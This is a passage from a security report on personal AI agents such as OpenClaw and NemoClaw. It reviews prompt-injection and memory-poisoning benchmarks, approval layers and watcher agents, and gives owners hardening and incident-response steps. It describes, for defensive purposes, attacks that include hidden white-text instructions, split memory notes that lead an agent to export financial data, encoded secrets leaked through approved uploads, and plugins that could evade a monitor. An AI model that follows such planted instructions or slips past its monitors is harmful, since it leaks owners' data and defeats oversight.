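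It isn't clear whether auditing caused either change, because SeClaw also cleared the context between tasks and received its requests differently. Niu and colleagues didn't switch off each defence in turn, so their estimates for individual defences come from comparing whole platforms. An owner shouldn't rely on memory auditing, but the result doesn't prove that it is useless.

### What the NemoClaw result can show

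The small difference between OpenClaw and NemoClaw could be chance. Each platform had 406 × 5 = 2,030 runs, and attacks succeeded in 1,086 on OpenClaw and 1,050 on NemoClaw. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.535 × 0.465 / 2,030 + 0.517 × 0.483 / 2,030) ≈ 0.016

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 points worse to 4.8 points better for NemoClaw. The interval is rough because the runs aren't independent. Comparing the platforms task by task could make the estimate more precise, but many tasks are similar, so the 2,030 runs contain less information than 2,030 unrelated tests would. Even so, NemoClaw clearly gave no large overall benefit on this benchmark.

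It is less clear how much of NemoClaw the researchers ran. They describe it only as OpenClaw with separate user accounts for the gateway and the program that runs tools. They don't say in the main text or the appendices whether OpenShell's network policy was active.

Niu and colleagues list NemoClaw as version 2026.3.11, which adds to the doubt because it looks like an OpenClaw release number. NemoClaw's own releases have numbers such as 0.0.85, so 2026.3.11 may refer to the copy of OpenClaw inside an early NemoClaw package.

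Even an active network policy would probably have changed few results. Sim-Google writes to a local file, so a leak through it creates no outside connection for OpenShell to block. This may help explain why outbound-data attacks succeeded in 311 of 730 runs on each platform. Many other attacks do their harm inside the sandbox, where the agent can write to its own memory and a plugin can copy passwords into another file.

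A script that sends passwords to an attacker's website would test OpenShell better. The benchmark describes a group of such scripts, though one example from the group only saves the passwords to a hidden file. The benchmark can also count a skill attack as successful once the hostile code runs, even if the data never reaches the attacker.

As tested, NemoClaw didn't make the model much harder to fool, and it didn't prevent the model from misusing what it was allowed to use. The result can't show how often the full product would stop stolen files from leaving a real computer.

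### A newer comparison that also measures usefulness

NemoClaw did better on RedClaw-Bench, published in October 2026. In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write attacks and the websites and files needed to test them. They selected 330 cases and ran the platforms with the official default settings.

In this study, the attacker could write only in outside content, such as emails and web pages, whereas Wang and colleagues told the agent directly what to record. In 150 cases, the attacker tried to plant harmful content in the agent's persistent state. In another 150, the content was already there, and the test measured whether it led to a harmful act. The remaining 30 cases tested ordinary prompt injection within one session.

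The researchers also recorded how often the agent completed the owner's task during an attack. The table gives averages, in per cent, across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some differ from the paper's averages because the table leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has no NemoClaw result. ZeroClaw is another security-focused agent.

| Platform | Harmful content planted | Owner's task completed | Planted content caused harm | Owner's task completed |
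|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 69.3 | 77.1 | 68.2 | 70.9 |
| NemoClaw | 56.2 | 74.0 | 50.9 | 53.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 31.1 | 70.0 | 34.2 | 58.4 |
| SeClaw | 11.8 | 48.4 | 9.6 | 47.1 |

NemoClaw did 13 to 17 points better than OpenClaw, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 20% of the planting attacks and 46% of the later attacks they generated passed the checks and succeeded. The 69.3% for OpenClaw therefore doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary hostile email would poison its memory.

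NemoClaw's benefit also depended on the model. With Sonnet 4.5, it lowered the attack success rate by two percentage points or less in either stage. With GPT-5.4, the rate of harm from planted content fell from 44.7% to 20.0%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 52.7% to 32.0%. Some of the apparent protection may have come from the agent doing less.

SeClaw blocked far more attacks but completed only about half of the owner's tasks. An owner might accept that for an agent that handles bank statements, but probably not for one that sorts newsletters. Large security gains don't always bring equally large losses in usefulness. ZeroClaw prevented more than half of the planting attacks that worked on OpenClaw and lost only about seven points in completed tasks.

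The two benchmarks gave different results for SeClaw with Gemini 3.1 Pro. SafeClawArena recorded an overall attack success rate of 49.8%, while RedClaw-Bench recorded 16.7% for planting harmful content and 13.3% for harm from content already in place. The attacks differ, and the SeClaw versions may too. SeClaw's developers host the code for RedClaw-Bench, and two RedClaw-Bench authors list NVIDIA as an affiliation. A repeat by an unconnected team would be useful, though neither fact makes the results wrong.

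### What happens when OpenShell controls the network

In a small November 2026 study, *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa directly tested the choice between blocking connections and allowing useful ones. They gave an agent jobs such as uploading a status report to an approved service, and they used hidden text to tell it to include a secret in the report or cause other harm.

The main experiments used a simplified sandbox, not OpenShell. With no network connection, none of the tested attacks caused harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first set and 12 of 24 in the second. All the failed runs involved legitimate uploads. When a separate program on the host sent approved requests for the agent, the uploads worked again, but the program also sent out the secrets.

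The researchers then looked for secrets in the outgoing text. Their first filter matched only complete lines from the secrets file, so it missed a password sent without its label. It allowed the harmless uploads, but also two attacks in the larger set.

A follow-up with OpenShell found the same conflict. In the 68 of 80 runs that produced valid results, OpenShell's restrictive policy stopped the tested attacks that an earlier check had missed. Allowing uploads through the separate program restored the useful work, but the agent also delivered encoded secrets in both runs of one attack. Singh and Srinivasa conclude that "destination authorization is not payload authorization", meaning that approving an address doesn't make everything sent there safe.

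Specifying the exact content the agent could publish worked better. A strict version blocked both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. A version that ignored those formatting differences accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks, but this test had only four runs.

The study used one small local model and didn't include attackers who adapted to the defences, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often OpenShell would protect a household. Still, it is better evidence than SafeClawArena about OpenShell's network limits, because the researchers checked what arrived at the destination.

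OpenShell's supervisor is software that an attacker might break into. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the supervisor and the agent in separate virtual machines that the processor isolates from each other. The prototype worked and slowed file access by less than 15%, but it cut network bandwidth by at least half. The paper doesn't claim that this design prevents misuse of an approved online service.

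### Human approval and separate watchers

*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw with 47 scenarios and six models. It then added an approval layer that checks each tool call, allows safe ones, blocks the most dangerous and pauses others until a person responds. The table gives the share of scenarios blocked, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate.

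| Model | Without the layer (%) | With the layer (%) | Extra scenarios blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0 | 91.5 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1 | 72.3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9 | 65.9 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7 | 31.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4 | 25.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0 | 19.1 | 1 |

The headline figure of 91.5% is mostly due to Claude's own refusals. Across all six models, the approval layer blocked only 18 of the 156 attacks that got through without it, or about 12%. It often failed to recognise an attack split into harmless-looking steps, so no one would have been warned.

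The calculation also can't show the layer making anything worse, because Shan and colleagues take the result without the layer and add the scenarios newly blocked with it. A model's behaviour can vary between runs, so an attack might fail without the layer and succeed with it, but that wouldn't lower the final figure.

The study didn't test the approval step with real people. It leaves that, and the effect on usefulness, to future work. Its figures therefore don't account for an owner who approves a dangerous action by mistake or gets tired of harmless requests.

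The paper's 17% figure for "sandbox escape" is the average share of attacks blocked in only three scenarios, such as a request to read a system file outside the agent's folder. The "sandbox" was just that folder, and in the first round the test software recorded access outside the folder but didn't block it. The result shows that models often cross a folder boundary, but it isn't evidence that a container or OpenShell failed.

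A later guide, *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), mistakenly gives 17% as the average for all 47 scenarios. Without the approval layer, the six models averaged about 45%.

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that combines written safety rules, a plugin and a second agent, the Watcher. The Watcher follows the first agent's activity and can tell it to pause and ask the owner for confirmation. The researchers wrote 20 attacks in each of seven categories and ran them with GLM-5. Two people judged the outcomes.

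ClawKeeper stopped 85% to 90% of the attacks in every category, compared with 45% to 70% for the other tools in the categories they supported. Each category had 20 attacks, and a result of 18 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%, so ClawKeeper's true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

The researchers also chose the attacks used to test their own product, and compared a combination of defences with tools built for narrower jobs. They give no result for OpenClaw without added defences, so readers cannot tell how many attacks GLM-5 would have refused by itself.

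The Watcher is promising because a hostile email to the first agent can't simply uninstall it. But it gets its information from plugins inside that agent and relies on it to pause when signaled. A malicious plugin might be able to hide activity or ignore the signal. To be dependable, the Watcher would need its own way to observe and block actions.

### Guardrails for learned skills

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the most relevant test of Hermes Agent, compared how it and OpenClaw save new skills. The test used GPT-5 and ran 40 attacks three times each. OpenClaw's approval step stopped all 40 from making lasting changes, while some attacks in every category succeeded on Hermes.

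Hermes has a scanner for skills installed from outside, but its background review saved new skills without running that scanner. A harmful step picked up during a task could therefore become part of a skill.

The OpenClaw result is less reassuring now, because the paper dates from June, before OpenClaw made automatic learning the default. Owners have to choose "propose" mode to get protection similar to what the paper tested, and they still have to reject harmful changes themselves.

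### Why success rates are hard to compare

A model can look almost safe on one benchmark and very vulnerable on another. Li and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded no more than 1% of the time on two older benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. When the same models ran on OpenClaw in RedClaw-Bench, harmful content entered persistent state in 64.7% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 62.0% for Sonnet 4.5. A low rate on an old benchmark may mean only that developers have learned to stop those particular attacks.

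Studies also count different events as a successful attack, so *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) recommends separating changes in the model's response, changes in its plan or actions, and verified harm to a system. If a study counted only changed responses, a sandbox would look useless even when it blocked a leak.

Published percentages should also come with the number of cases and a margin of error, so that readers can judge how much of a difference between two defences might be chance. For example, *SecureClaw* (2026), which describes a different defence from SeClaw, reports that its defence allowed 4 of 629 AgentDojo attacks, a rate of 0.64% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17% to 1.62%.

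A fixed collection of attacks is easier to defend against than an attacker who can try again. Some newer studies use adaptive attackers, who change their approach after seeing how the agent responds. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026), the attacker keeps the same harmful goal but revises the wording after each attempt. But the attacker writes as the user, so the test doesn't show what a stranger could do through email.

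*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) is closer to that case because it changes only the hostile text that the agent finds in outside content. However, it uses AgentDyn's simulated tasks, not a household agent in OpenShell. RedClaw-Bench runs real agent software, but its attacks were developed against OpenClaw and reused unchanged on the other platforms. Attacks designed specifically for NemoClaw or SeClaw would probably succeed more often than those results suggest.

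Usefulness has to be tested separately with and without an attack, because an agent may work well normally but stop whenever it finds suspicious text, or it may be too restricted to do much at any time. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* measures usefulness under both conditions, and *EvoRiskBench* (2026) measures how often agents complete the user's task during an attack. RedClaw-Bench measures usefulness only during an attack, and SafeClawArena does not measure it at all, so neither shows how much usefulness an owner would lose on an ordinary day with NemoClaw or SeClaw.

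The platform comparisons also used models that now have successors. SafeClawArena found that the same platform could help one model and make another worse, so its results can't be assumed to hold for a new model.

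## How should an owner configure an agent, and do people keep to the settings?

No tested guardrail stops every attack, so an owner's settings should also limit the damage from an attack that succeeds. For example, an owner might run OpenClaw in a NemoClaw sandbox on a Mac mini at home. The assistant reads email, manages the family calendar, talks to its owner over Telegram and uses a cloud model.

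### What official bodies advise

Some authorities would discourage even this modest assistant. The news site PPC Land reports that on 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned against OpenClaw and similar agents, citing data breaches and account takeovers. MLex's *Autonomous AI agents expose users to cyber dangers, Dutch data watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the authority told individuals and companies to keep such tools off sensitive systems.

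Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) accepts careful experiments with OpenClaw, but its *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. The guidance recommends a dedicated device, separate accounts for the agent, and several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, but wrote it for organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* says the advice includes sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will follow. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* also lists the ability to halt an agent quickly. According to Greenberg, the NCSC said in earlier guidance that an agent isn't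 ready for use if people can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

IMDA's recommendation not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods conflicts with the purpose of a personal agent. OpenClaw's heartbeat, for example, runs day and night. An owner can partly follow the recommendation by running scheduled tasks only during waking hours and denying the agent any action that would be hard to undo.

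### What the assistant can read and do

Before choosing settings, the owner should list what the agent can reach:

- **Private data:** email, the calendar, the agent's memory and transcripts, and the keys to its accounts.
- **Untrusted input:** every email and attachment, and every calendar invitation, since anyone who knows the address can send one.
- **Outward actions:** Telegram messages, calendar changes and requests to the model provider.

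An agent with calendar access can leak data even if it can't send email. When it adds a guest to an event, the calendar service usually emails the guest the event's description, which could contain text from a private letter.

The owner's main mailbox also receives password-reset links from other services. An attacker who controls an agent with access to that mailbox may be able to take over the owner's shopping and social media accounts, so the agent should have its own mailbox. A rule in the main mailbox can forward bills, school notices and appointment reminders to the agent, and leave out password resets and medical letters. This also brings the agent closer to IMDA's advice on sensitive data.

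### The settings

The table gives one reasonable configuration for this assistant.

| Choice | Setting | Risk reduced | Risk left | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host account | A dedicated Mac mini on a guest network, with a standard user account | Access to family files, browsers and home devices | Misuse of the agent's own accounts | The agent can't open family documents or use home devices |
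| Credentials | Accounts created for the agent, with their keys outside the sandbox | Theft of the owner's passwords and keys | Harmful requests through the agent's accounts | The owner has to forward mail and share a calendar |
| File paths | One working folder | Scripts that read or delete other files | Damage to anything in that folder, including memory | The owner has to copy in each document |
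| Allowed hosts | The mail, calendar, Telegram and model services | Data sent to unfamiliar sites | Leaks through the four allowed services | No web search or browsing |
| Skills | None from a marketplace unless the owner has read every file | Hostile scripts and instructions | Mistakes in the owner's review | Fewer ready-made abilities |
| Memory writes | Approval for learned skills, and a weekly look at changed memory | Poisoning that lasts for months | Harm before the weekly check | Slower learning and some reading |
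| Approvals | No shell commands, and no permission to send email | Destructive commands and unwanted email | Harmful calendar changes | The owner has to send each reply |
| Logs | Kept for three months, outside the sandbox | An attack that nobody can reconstruct | Private text in the logs | Some upkeep |
| Backups | Dated copies that the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of memory or calendar entries | Planted text in recent copies | Almost none |

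Signing the dedicated computer into the family's Apple account could sync photos and saved passwords to it. OpenClaw also needs frequent updates. IMDA reports that the database OpenCVE listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities by late April 2026, with over 100 rated high severity and more than ten rated critical.

Each gateway should serve one person, or people who trust each other with everything the agent can read. OpenClaw doesn't treat a shared gateway as a barrier between its users. Parents who don't want a teenager to read their mail through the agent should set up a second gateway for the teenager.

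The sources disagree about how safe OpenClaw's default settings are. OpenClaw's *Security*, from November 2026, calls them "conservative", while IMDA calls them permissive. The defaults are fairly strict about who can contact the agent. The gateway accepts only local connections on an ordinary installation, and an unknown sender on most chat apps gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But the defaults are loose about what the agent can do. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that the sandbox is off and that the agent runs commands on the host without asking.

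An owner who doesn't use NemoClaw can start from OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*, a copy-and-paste configuration. It keeps the gateway local, requires a token, and denies shell commands, file tools and scheduled jobs. The owner can then re-enable individual tools. This assistant needs file tools for its own workspace to update its memory. Denying all shell commands works only if the mail and calendar services have their own tools, because many skills work by running commands.

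The rules about senders don't make an email safe to read, because OpenClaw checks who started a request, not who wrote the attachments, quoted messages and web pages that end up in the context. By default, OpenClaw also lets an agent with the message tool write to other conversations and other chat apps, so the owner should restrict the tool to their own chat.

IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, not only through instructions to the model. For email, the simplest way to do this is to give the agent a read-only key, which can't send anything. The agent writes a suggested reply in Telegram, and the owner copies it into their usual mail program and sends it.

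The calendar is harder to restrict because the agent has to write to it. A rule that checks only the type and address of a request can't detect whether an event has an outside guest. The owner can share one family calendar and keep the others private. The owner can also tell the agent never to invite anyone, but the agent might not follow that instruction.

OpenClaw's "propose" mode covers learned skills but not MEMORY.md. A nightly job on the Mac, outside the sandbox, can copy the workspace and mark changed lines in the memory files. Reading those changes line by line can still miss an attack split across notes that each look reasonable alone. IMDA gives the example of one note with an instruction to gather all financial data in one place, and another with an instruction to export any such collection to an outside backup. The owner should therefore check every new address or destination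 against a source other than the agent.

An owner who keeps OpenClaw's default logging settings could lose the record of a break-in but still have years of private messages on disk for an intruder to read. According to IMDA, the gateway writes its log to a temporary folder that the computer clears at each restart. The transcripts contain full conversations and stay on the disk indefinitely unless the owner sets a limit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

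The owner should also set a monthly spending limit with the model provider. NVIDIA warns that an unattended agent can run up costs when the provider charges by the amount of text.

### How presets widen access

The owner chooses a tier when installing NemoClaw. The default, Balanced, lets the agent download packages and models from npm, PyPI, Homebrew and Hugging Face. These downloads are useful to a programmer but not to an assistant that reads email. For an always-on assistant with little outside access, NVIDIA recommends the Restricted tier without web search. Choosing web search adds a connection to a search company even in the Restricted tier.

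| Preset | What the owner wants | What else it allows |
|---|---|---|
| `github` | Help with code repositories | Changes to repositories and issues, including a push that puts private files in a public repository |
| `npm` | JavaScript packages | Malicious packages, over a connection whose contents OpenShell doesn't inspect |
| `pypi` | Python packages | Malicious packages, though OpenShell blocks publishing |
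| `brew-balanced` | Other programs, through Homebrew | Malicious packages |
| `slack` | Messages to one work channel | Messages to every channel the bot can use |
| `telegram` | Messages to the owner | Messages to every chat the bot can use |
| `outlook` | Help with one mailbox | Whatever the mail account's own permissions allow |

Presets are riskier when combined. A package preset can let hostile code into the sandbox, and a messaging or code-hosting preset may give that code a way to send data out.

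The tiers also bundle services that an owner may not need. In June 2026, NVIDIA described an Open tier that allowed Slack, Discord, Telegram, Jira and Outlook. An owner who only wants Telegram should add the `telegram` preset to the Restricted tier. The Personal tier opens the ordinary web ports to almost any address. NemoClaw won't remove this tier from a running sandbox, so an owner who wants to leave it has to create a new sandbox.

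Individual approvals can be just as broad. If the agent asks for an image stored on a content delivery network, a service that hosts files for many websites, approving that address lets the agent fetch anything else stored there. According to NVIDIA's security page, ClawHub's address also accepts both downloads and uploads by default. An owner who wants no marketplace skills should check the policy for that entry.

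### If the assistant moves to a rented server

An owner can keep the same agent mailbox, shared calendar and skill rules on a rented server, but should secure the gateway more carefully. OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections by default, unlike an ordinary installation. The owner should change this setting, connect through an SSH tunnel and close all other incoming ports in the hosting company's firewall.

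Every browser or device that opens the control panel should go through pairing. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, from May 2026, warned that turning off pairing and then opening a tunnel to the server could expose the control panel to the public with no login. OpenClaw 2026.9.1 ignores the old NemoClaw option for turning pairing off, so an owner who relies on that option may be unable to connect.

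An agent on a rented server no longer needs the guest network, but the owner can't unplug the machine in an emergency. The owner has to shut it down from the hosting company's control panel instead, and should practise doing this from a phone. Logs and transcripts are now on somebody else's hardware, which is a reason to move older ones home and delete them from the server. The owner should also keep the memory backups at home, in case an intruder deletes everything on the server.

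### How to check that a rule is active

Software may not enforce a rule that an owner has set in its configuration file. OpenClaw's February 2026 documentation described owners who had filled in the sandbox settings but left the sandbox off. If they had also set commands to run in the sandbox, OpenClaw ran them directly on the host. By September, OpenClaw had been changed so that these commands failed instead.

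Three commands show what is in force:

- `openclaw sandbox explain` prints where the agent's commands will run and under what limits.
- `openclaw approvals get` shows the approval policy the owner requested, the host's own policy and the combined result, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*.
- `openclaw security audit` flags changes that have weakened the configuration.

IMDA also recommends negative tests, in which the owner asks for something the rules should prevent. For the assistant on the Mac mini, four harmless tests cover most of the settings:

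1. Put a text file with a made-up sentence outside the permitted folder and ask the agent to quote it.
2. Ask the agent to open an ordinary website that isn't on the list, and look for the blocked request in OpenShell's interface.
3. Write to the bot from a second Telegram account and check that it sends only a pairing code.
4. Ask the agent to send an email to the owner's own address, and check that nothing arrives.

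If the model declines, the owner learns nothing about the sandbox. The test counts only if OpenShell or the mail service blocks an actual attempt. For files and websites, the owner can open a terminal in the sandbox and try the same access without involving the model. Repeating the tests after every update is worthwhile because an update can change a default.

### What to do after a suspected compromise

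The steps below are for an owner who notices a message they didn't ask for, an unfamiliar guest on a calendar event or an unexplained line in MEMORY.md. They combine OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* with IMDA's advice on rebuilding, adapted to the Mac mini.

1. **Stop the agent.** Stop the sandbox, or, if OpenClaw runs directly on the Mac, quit its app or end the gateway process. An owner who is away from home can go to step 2 first, since the agent can't use a mailbox after losing access to it.
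2. **Revoke its access from another device.** In the settings of the mail and calendar accounts, remove the agent's access and sign out all sessions. Then replace the Telegram bot token, the model key and the gateway's token. A new password alone may not cancel a key that the service issued earlier.
3. **Save the evidence before restarting the Mac.** Copy the transcripts, the memory files and the gateway log. If the log is still in the temporary folder, a restart will erase it.
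4. **Find out what happened.** Look through sent messages, calendar changes and mail-forwarding rules, which an intruder can use to keep receiving mail. OpenClaw also recommends checking for recent changes to plugins, to the gateway's network settings and to the list of people who can message the agent.
5. **Rebuild from a clean copy.** Delete the sandbox and create a new one, which also removes every address the owner approved along the way. Restore only the memory entries and skills that the owner has read.
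6. **Repeat the negative tests** before reconnecting the mailbox.

For a local computer, IMDA suggests restoring a known-good disk image. The safest image is one the owner made right after installation, before the agent had read any email. If an intruder may have escaped the sandbox, the owner should restore the whole Mac from that image, not just rebuild the sandbox.

Tencent Cloud's *OpenClaw Server Security Incident Response and Handling* recommends that the owner of a rented server block all incoming traffic except their own connection, then stop the container without deleting it. It also recommends taking a snapshot of the disk. The snapshot preserves evidence, but the owner shouldn't restore the agent from it. IMDA advises building a new server from a clean image, because a restart leaves the intruder's changes in place.

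### How owners lose track of their own rules

An owner can choose sensible settings and still misunderstand how they combine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenClaw's design as of February 2026 had separate rules for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, with a complicated order of precedence. An audit may miss the resulting mistakes, because every setting can be valid even though the combination isn't what the owner meant.

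An owner could tighten OpenClaw's general approval rule and still have an agent that runs commands freely, because of a forgotten exception from months earlier. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an old approval setting for one agent or session overrides a newer general one in the main configuration, even if the old setting is looser. The host also keeps its own approvals file, and if that file is stricter than the main configuration, the stricter rule applies.

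The strict rule is therefore safer in the host's approvals file. The owner also has to turn off "elevated" mode, because its `full` setting skips approvals. Even the approvals file offers little protection if the agent runs without a sandbox under the owner's account, since the agent could edit the file.

Eykholt and colleagues didn't study owners, so they have no figure for how often people make such mistakes. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Fortune (2026) that people could accidentally give OpenClaw more authority than they realise, but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. The many gateways that owners have left reachable from the internet are better evidence that set-up mistakes are common, though most of them required a token.

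### Do people read approval prompts?

The best data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention because they see so many prompts. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

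Most commands are harmless and even a careful user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

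Many users also reduce the number of permission prompts they get. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of these rules seem to have been very broad. Some allowed any command, and many more allowed any code run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. OpenClaw's `strictInlineEval` setting gives partial protection by requiring approval for code typed directly into an interpreter, even if the owner has approved the interpreter itself.

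Careful reading doesn't always help either. In a test of a coding assistant for GitHub, Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in a bug report using formatting that made them invisible to the developer but not to the assistant. The assistant's makers had argued that a developer who assigned it a report consented to everything it did. An owner who asks an agent to handle an email with white text on a white background also can't see everything the agent reads.

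Anthropic responded by replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers rejected only six of the dangerous commands it let through, so human review added almost nothing.

Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be at home because they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't clearly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. That supports the experiment's result, but the people who chose auto mode may have had different habits or work.

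OpenClaw has a similar `auto` mode, which runs commands on the owner's allowlist and sends the rest to an automatic reviewer before asking a person. Anthropic's 89% figure doesn't apply to this reviewer, which is a different program. If OpenClaw needs to ask a person but can't reach one, it follows the owner's fallback setting. That setting should be `deny`, because OpenClaw's no-prompt default also sets the fallback to allow everything.

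These figures come from programming and may not apply to a household agent. A coding agent can ask dozens of questions a day about commands that even a programmer needs time to understand. A personal agent might ask only twice a day, and a question like "Send this letter to the school?" is much easier to judge. But the owner may answer on a phone while cooking dinner and can't undo a sent letter, whereas a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. None of the sources includes an approval rate for owners of OpenClaw or Hermes Agent.

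People seem to engage more with some questions than with others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something different rather than because they saw a danger, but they had to read the plan to know that. An owner should therefore reserve prompts for actions such as sending money or deleting files, and have each prompt name the recipient or the file. For everything else, a fixed limit such as the read-only mail key is better than a prompt because it stays equally effective over time.
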